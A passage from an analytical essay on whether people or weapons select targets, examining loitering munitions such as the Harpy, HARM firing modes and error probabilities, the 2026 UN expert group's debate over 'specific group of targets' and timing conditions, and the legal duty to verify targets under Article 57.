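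The Swarm Forge solicitation also calls for the ability to adjust confidence thresholds and classification types during a mission. Lowering the threshold lets the software label more objects as military vehicles. If someone does this after approving a list, the list need not change, but the software may propose many more additions to it. An approval that depends on the software's labels should probably lapse when the labelling changes.

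### Lists that are too long to review

One operator may soon be responsible for many more targets. The Pentagon is developing software that lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet of drones and other uncrewed vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). When the *Journal* reported on Swarmer, the company had tested its software with up to 25 drones but had designed it for up to 690. An operator who spent 20 seconds reviewing a separate target for each of 690 drones would need almost four hours.

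If reviews are slower, the first few approvals may be out of date by the time the last target is reviewed. An officer who spends three minutes on each of 100 targets will take about five hours. Ten officers sharing the work could finish in half an hour, but no one person would have judged the whole list, and somebody would still have to consider which combinations of attacks are acceptable.

A long target list is riskier than a short one if people take less care over each entry. Length alone doesn't raise the risk. If 2% of the entries are wrong, ten missiles sent to ten different targets have just under a 20% chance of hitting at least one target listed by mistake, whether the list has ten entries or a hundred. If hurried review of a long list raises the share of wrong entries to 10%, the chance rises to about two in three.

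These figures assume that the missiles go to entries at random, but assignment software favours high-value targets. If an analyst mistakes a bus for a mobile missile launcher, the bus gets a launcher's value and moves towards the top of the list. With 100 targets and ten missiles, the software may assign a missile to the bus and none to dozens of correctly identified lorries. Reviewers with limited time should therefore start with the most valuable entries, and check most carefully any whose value depends on one uncertain identification.

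Approving a long enough list of targets is much like approving a class. An officer who approves every known air-defence radar in a region after glancing at a summary has considered radars in general, and perhaps a few in particular. The list still excludes any radar that analysts have not found, which is a real limit. But listing each target separately does not mean that the officer judged each one.

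A commander can avoid some of this by approving fewer targets. Ten missiles might need a list of 12 or 15 targets, so that a missile has an alternative if its target has moved or another missile has already destroyed it. With a list of 100, the software would choose which ten to attack, and the officers would have spent most of their time reviewing targets that nobody was going to attack.

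## Weapons sent to search an area for a class of target

A list of radars leaves out those that analysts have not found. These are often the ones an air force most wants to destroy, because the crew of a mobile radar can hide it and keep it silent until an aircraft comes within range. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the early 1990s, can search for them. Its users can launch it without knowing where any radar is, or even whether the area contains one.

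### What the Harpy's users decide

The Harpy is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Sari describes how it works, following the account of its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries. The users program a search area before launch. The Harpy flies there, circles and scans for radar signals. It compares any signal it receives with a stored library of signals from known hostile air-defence systems. If the match is close enough, it dives at the transmitter and explodes. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. A radar crew can therefore save themselves by switching off, but the attacker still benefits because a silent radar can't guide missiles at aircraft.

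The American High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) also homes in on radar signals. The table compares a Harpy sent to search with a HARM fired at a radar that the crew has already located.

| What has to be settled | HARM fired at a located radar | Harpy sent to search |
|---|---|---|
| The class of target | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Which signals match, and how closely | People, before launch | People, before launch |
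| Which radar to attack | The crew, before launch | The weapon, during the search |
| Where the attack happens | At the radar the crew located | Wherever the weapon finds a match within the area people set |
| When the attack happens | At the end of a short flight | Whenever the weapon finds a match within the time people allow |

In a 2021 comparison that Sari cites, Kelsey Atherton wrote that the Harpy could search for 2.5 hours, whereas HARM has only a short flight in which to find its target. In 2.5 hours, a crew could drive a mobile radar into the area, set it up and start transmitting. The Harpy might then destroy a radar that was outside the area when the operator launched the weapon.

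Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) write in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that loitering weapons hunting for radars operate "very much like an anti-radiation missile". This fairly describes the last few minutes of flight, but it leaves out what the person who launched the weapon knew at the time, which Scharre considers the key difference.

Each weapon can also be used the way the other usually is. Suppose scouts have located one radar on a hilltop, and an operator sends a Harpy there with a search area so small and a time limit so short that nothing else is likely to match. The operator has selected that radar just as much as a HARM crew would have. Who selected the target therefore depends on how the weapon is used as well as which weapon it is.

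The US directive classifies weapons rather than individual attacks, so one attack on a known radar would not make the Harpy semi-autonomous, because its users also intend it to search for targets on its own. Just Security says the Harpy was "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. That seems too cautious for its normal use, since the directive's 2023 text says that a class of target is not a specific target group.

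Users can leave more of the target selection to a later version, the Harpy NG. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its users can load several scenarios in advance. Such weapons may follow preset rules to rank the radars they find, and move on to secondary targets if they cannot find the preferred ones. The users have then chosen a method for picking among radars they may know nothing about.

### HARM's other firing modes

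Crews can fire the HARM missile in three main ways, usually called self-protect, target of opportunity and pre-briefed. They do not always start with a located radar.

In self-protect mode, the aircraft's warning receiver detects a threatening radar and the crew fires at it. They may know only the radar's type and direction, but they are responding to one particular radar. If there are several threatening radars at once, software may determine which one the crew sees first, though the crew still approves the shot.

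A target of opportunity is a radar that the missile's seeker detects while the missile is still attached to the aircraft. The crew can then decide whether to attack it. This also counts as human selection under the US rule, even though the crew did not know about the radar when they took off.

Pre-briefed shots are harder to classify. The crew fires towards a place chosen in planning, and the seeker looks for a programmed type of signal during the flight. If intelligence has located a radar there and nothing nearby is likely to match, a person has selected that radar, as with an anti-ship missile fired at a well-tracked destroyer. But a crew may fire in case some radar in the area switches on while friendly aircraft are passing. The crew then chooses only a class and a rough area, and the missile selects the radar, as a Harpy would on a very short search.

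Sari uses HARM as the classic example of a weapon that does not select its target. That is right when the crew fires at a radar it has identified, but not when it fires at any radar that switches on.

### What a radar signal leaves out

Sari considers the Harpy's share of the work modest, because it recognises a target by the same feature that defines the class. The user wants to attack hostile radars that are transmitting, and the Harpy searches for their transmissions. It also attacks as soon as it confirms a match, so it does not have to track one object among others for long.

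A radar's signal reveals its type but not necessarily whose it is. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems, so a library entry for an S-300 radar could match radars on both sides of the front. The user would then have to rely mainly on the search area to protect friendly radars. An enemy could also set up a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar, perhaps next to something the attacker would not want to hit.

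Vehicles are harder to recognise because most do not transmit a distinctive signal. In their 2017 survey, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that users of the Harpy's successors seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences. Against armoured vehicles and other valuable targets, an operator watched through the weapon's cameras and could abort until a few seconds before impact.

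Azerbaijan's forces used one of these successors, the Harop, in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, reportedly with an operator involved. They hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. Software that recognised buses could not have told volunteers from commuters. The operator probably couldn't have either from the video alone, but could have combined the video with other intelligence about that particular bus.

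### SPICE-250

Rafael, another Israeli arms company, makes the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with a camera. In June 2019 the company announced that the bomb could recognise targets automatically, using deep learning to learn a target's characteristics before the strike. As it nears the target area, the bomb compares its camera images with those characteristics.

Rafael says the pilot selects a type of target during the flight and also assigns a target to each bomb. This use is narrower than a Harpy-style search for targets that do not transmit. If the pilot has assigned a particular launcher, a person has selected it, and the recognition software only helps the bomb to find it.

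It is less clear what happens if the bomb cannot find the launcher. According to a 2019 report that Sari cites, Rafael said that whether the bomb may attack something else depends on the user's policy and rules of engagement. The company added that it might later let the bomb choose a secondary target automatically. A user might therefore be able to turn an order to hit one launcher into an order to hit any launcher, with little change to the bomb.

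Sari builds a harder, hypothetical case from this weapon, in which a similar bomb searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. It classifies whatever it finds, ranks the matches, tracks one and attacks. The case is not evidence that anyone has used a SPICE-250 this way. Sari's shorter account, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), blurs the difference by presenting the SPICE-250 as a fielded weapon that establishes for itself which object to attack.

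The hypothetical bomb would leave more to the software than the Harpy does, because it would rely on appearance. A launcher is a military target because of what it does, but the software would have to recognize it by its shape on the back of a truck. Sari gives the example of an ice-cream van that a sensor might misidentify as a rocket launcher. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that automatic target recognition rapidly became less reliable in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but even an excellent system can confuse two different things that look alike.

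It also matters when the learning stops. If it stops before launch, officers can show the software pictures of launchers and ice-cream vans and find out what it would attack. If it continues in flight, the class that the commander approved may no longer be the class the bomb is looking for. Rafael's announcement describes learning before the strike, which avoids this problem. Article 36's *Statement on human control to the UN discussions on autonomous weapons* argues for a general rule of this kind, under which a target profile could not change once a weapon is in use. (Article 36 is a British non-profit organisation that campaigns on weapons.)

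### What is known about the V2U

Russia's V2U drone may be closer to Sari's hypothetical bomb, but much less is known about it. According to Just Security, Russia deployed the drone in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio link.

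No independent technical study of the drone appears to be public. Ukrainian intelligence has good reason to study Russian drones closely, but also an interest in publicising the danger they pose. The claim is plausible, since cameras and processors that can recognise vehicles are cheap and widely available, but that doesn't establish how Russian units use the drone.

"Select" could also mean several things here. An operator might send the drone after a tank that a scout has found and let it recognise the tank in the last few hundred metres. Or the operator might send it along a road to attack the first military vehicle it sees. As with other weapons, investigators could not tell which from the hardware alone. They would need the drone's mission data, orders captured from the unit or testimony from its crew. Until such evidence appears, the V2U is a reported but unconfirmed example of a weapon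 that searches for a class of target.

### The case that choosing a class and an area is enough

Defenders of the class test can point out that the Harpy has no aims of its own. People decided that enemy radars were worth destroying, compiled the library, set the threshold and drew the search area. The Harpy then measured a signal and compared it with a number somebody had entered. If an officer orders soldiers to destroy every enemy radar in a valley, historians will say the officer chose the targets, even if the soldiers found each one.

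Britain drew a similar line in 2018. In a statement to the GGE on 10 April, which Sari reports, its delegation discussed the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles. The delegation said such systems can detect a target by parameters a controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning. In a second statement the next day, it treated detection by machines as not raising the same concerns as selection. By this reasoning, a Harpy would only detect radars, and the person who set the parameters would have selected them.

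Britain also defined autonomy very narrowly. Its military doctrine reserved the word for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without human oversight. Evans (2018), in *Too Early for a Ban*, observed that this made it easier for the government to say that it had no autonomous weapons and would not develop any. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Britain had earlier started developing a loitering weapon with a fully autonomous attack mode. That weapon, which never got beyond research and development, would probably not have counted as autonomous under the 2018 definition.

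Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* objected that this approach would leave governments free to develop weapons in which computers repeatedly choose the targets. By July 2018, Article 36's *Shifting definitions* had welcomed a new Ministry of Defence paper as a sign of flexibility. The ministry later withdrew the doctrine that contained the old definition.

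The Phalanx itself shows the problem with the British distinction. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to Parliament, says that the gun can reportedly track up to six targets at once, and that in automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages them. If several missiles approach together, the system has to fire at one of them first. Its rules for doing so may be simple and written entirely by humans, but it still picks one missile over the others. Calling this "detection" leaves no separate word for choosing which of the detected missiles to shoot at.

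The United States told the same group of experts in *Human Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that autonomy had already been used sensibly in "identifying, selecting, and determining whether and when to engage targets". It added that the machine need not be able to judge whether something is a lawful target. Saying openly that machines select targets seems the better approach, because a government can admit that a Harpy selects radars and still argue that using it is acceptable.

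*Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a British parliamentary briefing from POST, defines an automated system as one that performs set tasks within parameters set by people. The Harpy fits this definition well. But an automated system can still determine which of several objects to attack, so calling the Harpy automated does not establish who selected the target.

### Predictability

A more persuasive argument for the class test is that a search for a narrow class of target can be more predictable than an attack on a named one. In the earlier example, a missile fired at one destroyer among ten ships it could not tell apart had a 10% chance of hitting the right one. A Harpy over a desert where only the enemy has radars will hit an enemy radar or nothing.

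The comparison is a little unfair, because firing into that crowd of ships is a poor example of human selection. But the argument also works with a better example. An operator could correctly identify a commander's car, follow it into a crowded market and destroy it with a missile that hits exactly where intended. The operator would undoubtedly have selected the car, but the attack could still be far more dangerous to civilians than the Harpy's search.

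How predictable the search is depends heavily on what else is transmitting. Suppose, for illustration, that the area contains four enemy radars and two civilian ones, at an airport and a weather station. On each check, the Harpy recognises an enemy radar 90% of the time and mistakes a civilian radar for an enemy one 1% of the time. If all six are transmitting and the Harpy checks them in random order until it finds a match, there is about a 0.4% chance that it will attack a civilian radar.

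If the enemy has switched off all four of its radars, the Harpy can find only the civilian ones. Checking each of them once gives about a 2% chance of a mistaken attack. If it checks each one every five minutes for 2.5 hours, it makes 60 checks in total, and the chance of at least one mistake rises to about 45% if the errors are independent. They probably would not be, because a civilian radar that does not resemble anything in the library on the first check is unlikely to do so on the thirtieth. The true figure would therefore lie between 2% and 45%.

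A weapon searching for a class of target can therefore be more dangerous when no such target is present. If a commander sends one to search for hours in a place where there might be enemy radars, it is more likely to hit something else than if the commander has good evidence that radars are there. Limits on area and time reduce the risk in either case, regardless of who is said to have selected the target.

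### The radar that nobody knew about

None of this shows that the commander selected the radar that the Harpy destroys. Someone who sets a net for cod may be almost certain to catch cod, but has not chosen any particular fish. Similarly, a commander can be 99% sure that a Harpy will hit an enemy radar without knowing which radar it will hit, or even that this radar exists.

In a 2019 paper on target profiles, Article 36 separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". Artillery officers choose a place and time because they believe the target is there. With the second kind of weapon, which includes the Harpy, the commander describes the kind of thing to strike, and sensors determine where and when force is applied.

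However, Article 36's distinction is too broad to determine who selected a target. The second kind also includes some guided missiles and sensor-fuzed weapons, even when a person has chosen the ship or column of vehicles they attack. The Harpy differs from these because it can attack a radar when nobody has chosen that radar or any group containing it.

As with the tanks in a column, this ignorance often does little harm. It matters more when radars of the same type differ in ways their signals do not reveal, such as when one stands beside a clinic. The commander could exclude an entire type of radar by removing it from the library, but could not exclude an individual radar on the basis of circumstances nobody knew about.

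The officer who sends soldiers into the valley is in the same position, so that comparison supports the class test less than it seems to. The officer chooses what kind of thing to destroy, but a corporal looks at each radar and decides whether to blow it up. The officer's order is therefore only part of target selection, and no person makes the corporal's decision when a Harpy is sent instead.

The exception for the six tanks in the valley also applies here. If a commander has good evidence that an island holds three enemy radars, and that no others can arrive before the search ends, the commander selects those three by sending a Harpy to attack any radar there.

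## The 2026 United Nations wording on specific groups of targets

The GGE in Geneva needed a description of lethal autonomous weapons that covered a munition searching for any tank it can find, but not every homing missile. This required a rule about how specific a person's choice of target must be. The group's December 2025 draft did not exclude weapons whose targets people had chosen. By September 2026, the draft excluded weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", a phrase close to the one in the US rule.

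The United Nations publishes speech-recognition transcripts of the group's meetings, but they are not official records. One transcript omits the word "not" from a Mexican proposal, reversing the proposal's meaning. The transcripts are a good guide to governments' concerns but are less reliable for exact wording.

### How the exclusion entered the text

The group's Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft known as the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Subparagraph A added that a system still counts as one if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

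A weapon had to identify, select and engage targets to fall under the description. Without the sentence on parameters, a government could have argued that its weapon fell outside the description because officers who load a radar's signal into a library have already identified the target, leaving the weapon only to select and engage it. Norway later told the group that accepting identification as a third requirement had been a big concession, and that it could accept this because of the sentence on parameters.

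But the December text had no exception for a crew that had picked out one ship. A crew that fires a homing missile at a destroyer also sets parameters, and the seeker then arguably identifies, selects and engages the ship by itself. Some governments did not want the description to cover missiles that had been used for decades with little controversy.

Delegates discussed the draft again on 2–6 March (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The Chair's March suggestion contained an exclusion, which Pakistan's delegate read out on the morning of 31 August (United Nations, 2026, transcript). The table traces the exclusion from there.

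| Version | What people must have settled for a weapon to fall outside the description |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | No exclusion |
| March 2026 | "The specific target or targets" |
| 5 June 2026 | The specific target or "group of targets" |
| 11 August 2026, Chair's suggestion | The specific target or "specific group of targets" |
| 31 August 2026, Chair's revision | The same, "and the moment of engagement" |

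From March, the exclusion depended on the personnel "planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack". This wording covers a commander who approves a target list, whereas the US term "operator" may not.

The wording also excludes people whose work ended long before the attack from those who count as selecting a target. Under the first sentence of the subparagraph, a weapon remains covered even if a human being "designs, programs or otherwise determines" a set of potential targets. A programmer who wrote a default table ranking radars above lorries has therefore not selected a target in this sense. The delegate of the United Arab Emirates said the important difference was between programming a weapon and deciding on an attack.

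### Where to put the word "specific"

The June draft put "specific" only before "target", so a reader could take "group of targets" to mean any group, including all enemy tanks. The Chair suggested adding a second "specific" before "group". He called the change stylistic because he thought the June text already meant a specific group.

The ICRC wanted "specific" to describe the targets rather than the group, so that the exclusion would cover a "group of specific targets". It argued that the law allows attacks only on specific military objectives, and that each objective in a group must therefore be specific. It feared that otherwise someone could choose "tanks in general", leave the weapon to find one, and claim the exclusion. Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over a long period.

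In the United Nations (2026) transcript of that afternoon, Bangladesh's delegate said that the ICRC's wording, "group of specific targets", would make clear that a human had determined the individual targets within the group. On this view, human control should not end with defining a category. Panama also preferred the ICRC's wording, and Colombia could accept it.

The Chair replied that his word order was deliberate. If each member of the group has to be a specific target, the word "group" adds nothing, and the sentence might as well refer to "the specific target or targets", as it did in March. He was right about the grammar, but several delegations were happy to drop the word "group". Pakistan wanted to return to the March wording, Mexico proposed much the same, and Austria and Switzerland said they could support it.

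The disagreement was therefore substantive. Under the Chair's wording, a person can choose a column without considering each tank in it, which is the bounded-group test. Bangladesh's preferred wording is close to the every-member test. Weapons like BAT divide the tanks in a chosen column among themselves, so any state that wanted to keep such weapons outside the description had good reason to prefer the Chair's version.

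Not everyone who supported the ICRC wanted to go as far as Bangladesh. Austria's delegate called the change a clarification, meant to prevent anyone from reading "group" as a broad class from which the weapon could select targets. Stating clearly that a broad class does not count as a group would have addressed that concern without requiring a person to determine every member of the group.

Russia's position is unclear. Its delegate accepted the Chair's addition and rejected "group of specific targets" because, he said, a whole group could then become the target and nobody would have to ensure the acquisition of each element. That sounds more like an objection to the Chair's wording, and Brazil's delegate, speaking soon afterwards, counted Russia among those who wanted to move the word. There may be an error in the interpretation from Russian or in the transcript.

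### Groups defined by their features

Pakistan's delegate raised a more basic problem, arguing that armed forces in practice determine groups by their characteristics. Under the first sentence, a weapon can still fall within the description when a person has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the second, it falls outside the description if a person has determined a specific group. If "vehicles with this shape and heat in this district" counted as a specific group, the second sentence would undo the first and the description would cover very few weapons.

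Pakistan's main worry was a munition that chooses its own engagements after somebody sends it against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period. Pakistan offered to accept the Chair's wording if the record stated that a group defined only by target characteristics is not a specific group.

Israel had the opposite concern about the same overlap. Its delegate thought a "set of potential targets" sounded too much like a specific group of targets, so a weapon might remain covered even though people had selected its targets. Israel preferred an earlier version of the first sentence, which referred to "a set of characteristics of potential targets". That would have been clearer, because it would not describe a list of six vehicles, which is a set of potential targets.

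The United States also pointed out that a tank's designer determines its characteristics, while the people who program a weapon set the criteria by which it treats something as a target. The US delegate would have preferred to drop the reference to characteristics, but offered to mention "setting criteria for the system to engage a target". China wanted to delete the first sentence because it might make the description cover ordinary missiles. The Chair warned against this because he regarded the two sentences as a package.

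### One convoy, or combatants A, B and C

Norway at first preferred the ICRC's wording but changed its mind after talking to the Chair. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, its delegate gave a more detailed reading of the exclusion on the morning of 1 September than any other state did.

On this reading, a weapon falls outside the description if the operator has determined a single, highly individualised target, such as an enemy vehicle with a certain licence plate. It also falls outside if the operator has determined a single group with a clear common identity because its members are together in space and time, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". The operator need not have singled out the members of the convoy.

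But Norway would not apply the exclusion if an operator named combatants A, B and C, who are in different parts of the battlefield. Its delegate said that three people are not a specific group just because they are all enemy combatants.

An operator who has studied three people separately and decided to attack each of them has made a more specific choice than one who points at a convoy. Oddly, under this wording, only the weapon sent after the three people counts as autonomous. The operator could presumably avoid that classification by sending three weapons, each assigned one of the three people.

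Norway did not say why scattered targets should be treated differently, but there is a reasonable case for doing so. A weapon given three names has to search in three places, and may have to select whom to attack first or whom to leave out. The convoy is in one place, so the weapon has fewer chances to make a mistake. This is a good reason to regulate weapons with long lists, but it has little to do with whether a person chose the targets.

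### What the Chair put on the record

On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, the Chair stated how he understood the disputed words. In the United Nations transcript, he describes a specific group as a grouping determined by the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack. His example is "a particular formation that the personnel identified". On this reading, a category or class within which the system determines which objects to engage is not a specific group, so choosing such a category or class does not exclude the weapon.

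He then invited comments. Only Türkiye took the floor, and it did not object to this explanation.

The statement gave Pakistan most of what it had asked for and addressed Austria's concern about broad classes. It did not give Bangladesh what it wanted, because personnel can identify a formation without determining each vehicle in it. It also did not settle Norway's third case. The Chair did not require the members of a group to be near one another, so three named combatants, who are neither a category nor a class, seem to be a grouping that people have determined.

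The table shows how the readings divide. It assumes that the weapon can otherwise identify, select and engage targets by itself.

| What the personnel chose | Each member must be specific (Bangladesh, ICRC) | Norway's reading | Chair's recorded understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named vehicle | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A convoy, without considering each vehicle | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
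| Three named combatants in different places | Excluded | Covered | Probably excluded |
| Any tank in a valley in the next hour | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The last row is clearer under the United Nations wording than under the Pentagon's definition, which leaves some doubt about whether a boundary on a map can create a specific group. "Any tank in this valley" is still a class, though a small one, and the weapon determines which members of it to engage. The Chair's example also involves a formation that personnel identified, and they can hardly identify a group that nobody has found yet.

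The weakness in the Chair's explanation is that the system may also determine which vehicle to hit in a convoy. The difference between the convoy and the class must therefore be that, with the convoy, people had picked out the particular collection of vehicles from which the weapon chooses. The Chair probably meant this, but a government could quote only part of his explanation to argue that a weapon which picks tanks from a convoy is covered after all.

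### Whether a choice can grow stale

Brazil raised a different objection on 31 August. Its delegate understood the exclusion as meant to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, which operate for a fairly short time, so their users have a good idea of the circumstances in which they will strike. But the wording would also leave out a munition that someone directs at a specific target and that searches for hours or even days before striking. By then, the circumstances may have changed substantially. Brazil was especially worried about weapons used against people.

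It proposed that the personnel must determine the target "and the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland agreed that there was a loophole. Its delegate argued that the operator's original assessment degrades more the longer a system operates and the further it travels.

That afternoon the Chair added "and the moment of engagement" to address systems that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets. Delegations began criticizing the addition less than an hour later.

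Singapore pointed out that nobody who fires a missile or torpedo at a moving target can specify exactly when it will hit. Britain said the same of mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided weapons. India mentioned cruise missiles, whose users may know the target but not the exact moment of impact. China added the next day that weapons set off by something other than the user had existed since the First World War, and that the new condition would make the description cover many non-autonomous weapons.

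Türkiye explained the effect of the change most carefully. It said the original exclusion had one condition, that people determine the target, while the Chair's version had two, so a weapon that failed either would be covered. This would bring in loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles that had been excluded. Pakistan read the sentence the same way but welcomed the result. It would stop asking the Chair to move the word "specific" if he confirmed that a weapon had to meet both conditions to be excluded.

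Nigeria and Belgium feared the opposite, that a reference to timing would exclude more weapons. This seems mistaken, because adding a second condition to an exclusion can only make it narrower. Bangladesh raised a stronger form of this concern, that if an operator could satisfy the condition by setting a broad period, the system would still determine when to use force within it and the condition would achieve very little.

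### Moment, timing or circumstances

Several governments tried to keep the idea by changing the wording. Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement", which Brazil accepted and many others supported, including France, Ukraine, Canada and Norway. The United States proposed "the timing of the attack". Its delegate thought that personnel could not always know the exact moment but should actively consider the limits on timing. Japan preferred this version, partly because people can determine timing.

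Singapore objected that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, because even if an operator sets limits on a mission, the weather may change and the enemy may do something unexpected. Singapore suggested that personnel should determine the target and "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". The Republic of Korea supported this wording, but Brazil did not, because the exclusion could then apply even if the operators had no real knowledge of what the circumstances would be.

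Israel wanted to delete the condition. Its delegate argued that the essential question is who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon carries out that decision. In the delegate's view, people have already made the critical judgment once they have determined a specific target.

To see what the words would change, suppose an officer orders a drone to find one particular car and destroy it at any time in the next six hours. Suppose also that a crew fires a homing missile at one particular ship, which the missile will reach in about 12 minutes.

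| Condition added to the choice of target | Drone with six hours to find a car | Missile that takes 12 minutes to reach a ship |
|---|---|---|
| None | Excluded | Excluded |
| Moment of engagement | Covered | Covered, if "moment" means the exact time of impact |
| Timing of the attack | Unclear, because six hours might count as timing | Excluded |
| Circumstances of engagement | Probably covered, because the officer cannot know who will be near the car | Excluded, if the crew has a good picture of the area |
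| Taking anticipated circumstances into account | Excluded, if the officer considered them | Excluded, if the crew considered them |

Britain's wording separates the two cases best, though it would need a definition. Singapore's is the easiest to apply, but it amounts to a duty to think before attacking. Under it, if a careful officer and a careless one sent the same drone after the same car, only the careless officer's drone would count as autonomous.

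Israel seems to be right about who selected the car. If the officer chose it at nine and the drone destroys it at three, the officer still selected that car, even if a family has since got into it. Brazil's worry that the choice no longer reflects what the officer would want is serious, but it is a separate issue from who selected the target.

Israel's argument is weaker for groups. A car remains the same car all day, but a tank formation can scatter, and then the passage of time can affect who selects the target as well as whether the attack is still wise. A stricter time limit for groups than for single objects would have been reasonable, but no delegation seems to have proposed one.

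### The argument that other paragraphs cover timing

Another reason India and Singapore wanted to leave time out of the description was that a later part of the draft already listed measures such as limits on how long a weapon operates and over what area. Singapore thought these measures covered the matter in more detail than a few words in paragraph 25 could. Japan also pointed to the measures, but still supported mentioning the timing of the attack in the description.

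This argument has a gap. In the December text and the later drafts, those limits are measures for the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems. If the exclusion takes the kind of loitering drone that worried Brazil out of that category because somebody chose its target, the limits on duration, which are meant to deal with long searches, don't apply to it.

In response to such concerns, France's delegate said that a weapon outside the description is still subject to the law of armed conflict. That is true, so excluding a weapon does not make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful. But the measures were supposed to give more practical guidance than the general law does, and that guidance would not apply to excluded weapons.

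Norway would have preferred to cover such weapons and deal with them in the operative rules. Its delegate saw little harm in covering ordinary missiles too, since they raise few concerns about human control and the rules would require little of their users. Governments that own many missiles may have been less sure what later rules would require of them.

### What survived

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Chair's statement that day shows that the subparagraph kept "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof" in its first sentence and "specific group of targets" in its second. The efforts to reverse the word order and to drop the reference to groups had both failed.

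It is unclear from the transcripts what happened to the timing condition. The Chair explained the exclusion at some length without mentioning moment, timing or circumstances. On the same occasion, Türkiye, which had strongly opposed any timing condition, listed its reservations about the report and did not include one about timing. This suggests that the group dropped or greatly weakened the condition, but the evidence is indirect, and the delegates still had an evening of work ahead. The report's own text is the source to rely on for whether a weapon with a long search time is excluded.

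The Chair also explained that the paragraph's opening words cover a system that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention, regardless of what its designers intended or what its main function is. He recorded that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to include such criteria. China and Israel had both wanted wording about design. The Pentagon, by contrast, classifies a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend it to do.

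Capability and the exclusion do not fit together perfectly, because a drone's capability stays the same from one attack to the next while people may choose its target in one attack and not in another. If an officer sends a drone after one known tank on Monday and after any tank on Tuesday, the exclusion seems to apply only on Monday.

This makes sense for rules about using weapons, because each attack has its own planners. It works less well for rules about designing and testing weapons, because engineers build the drone before anyone has planned an attack. The simplest solution would be to treat any capable system as covered during development and apply the exclusion only to particular attacks. This is consistent with the Chair's remark that what matters is what a system can do, but he did not state it explicitly.

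### The standing of the text

The group calls paragraph 25 a working characterisation, meaning that it describes the weapons under discussion but does not legally define them. Another subparagraph lets governments modify the characterisation later and include or exclude certain types of system. Pakistan's delegate stressed that the characterisation does not prohibit or permit anything. Whether a weapon falls under it does not determine whether the weapon or its use is lawful.

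The Chair's explanation of "specific group" has even less standing, because it was made before adoption. Governments can cite it as evidence of what they had agreed to, but may disagree about how much weight it deserves.

Türkiye placed on record that the report creates no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. According to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate said that the outcome was well below expectations and that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. The delegate still wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin on the basis of what remained.

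The report recommended that the convention's review conference in November consider and endorse the agreed elements, and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue.

### The decision of November 2026

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that its members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. They decided instead that the experts should keep developing rules. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site, reported that this work will continue until 2028 and that the experts are to recommend whether the result should be binding.

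News organisations described the result very differently. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, presented it as a step towards an agreement. The *Guardian* described talks that had collapsed after Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. States agreed to a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, but the instrument may have no legal force.

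The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a change to the wording on targets. Bot Mutiny names seven states that led the push for a treaty within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Most of them had also wanted a narrower exclusion in paragraph 25. Türkiye had insisted on preserving the exclusion in full, and Israel had called it a necessary safeguard. Norway warned in August that it would be easier to narrow a broad description later than to broaden a narrow one. In the two years of talks that remain, the states that want long searches covered will have to persuade those that do not.

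## Whether choosing a category satisfies the legal duty to verify a target

People who plan attacks already have a legal duty to check their targets, whatever the talks in Geneva produce. The duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and from customary law, which also binds countries outside the treaty. A commander who sends a Harpy to hunt for radars has chosen a category of target. Lawyers disagree about whether that commander can finish checking before launch, when nobody knows which radar the weapon will hit.

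### What Article 57 requires

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans an attack or decides on one must take every feasible step to check that the targets are military objectives, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, while a bus might contribute only by its use, while it is carrying soldiers.

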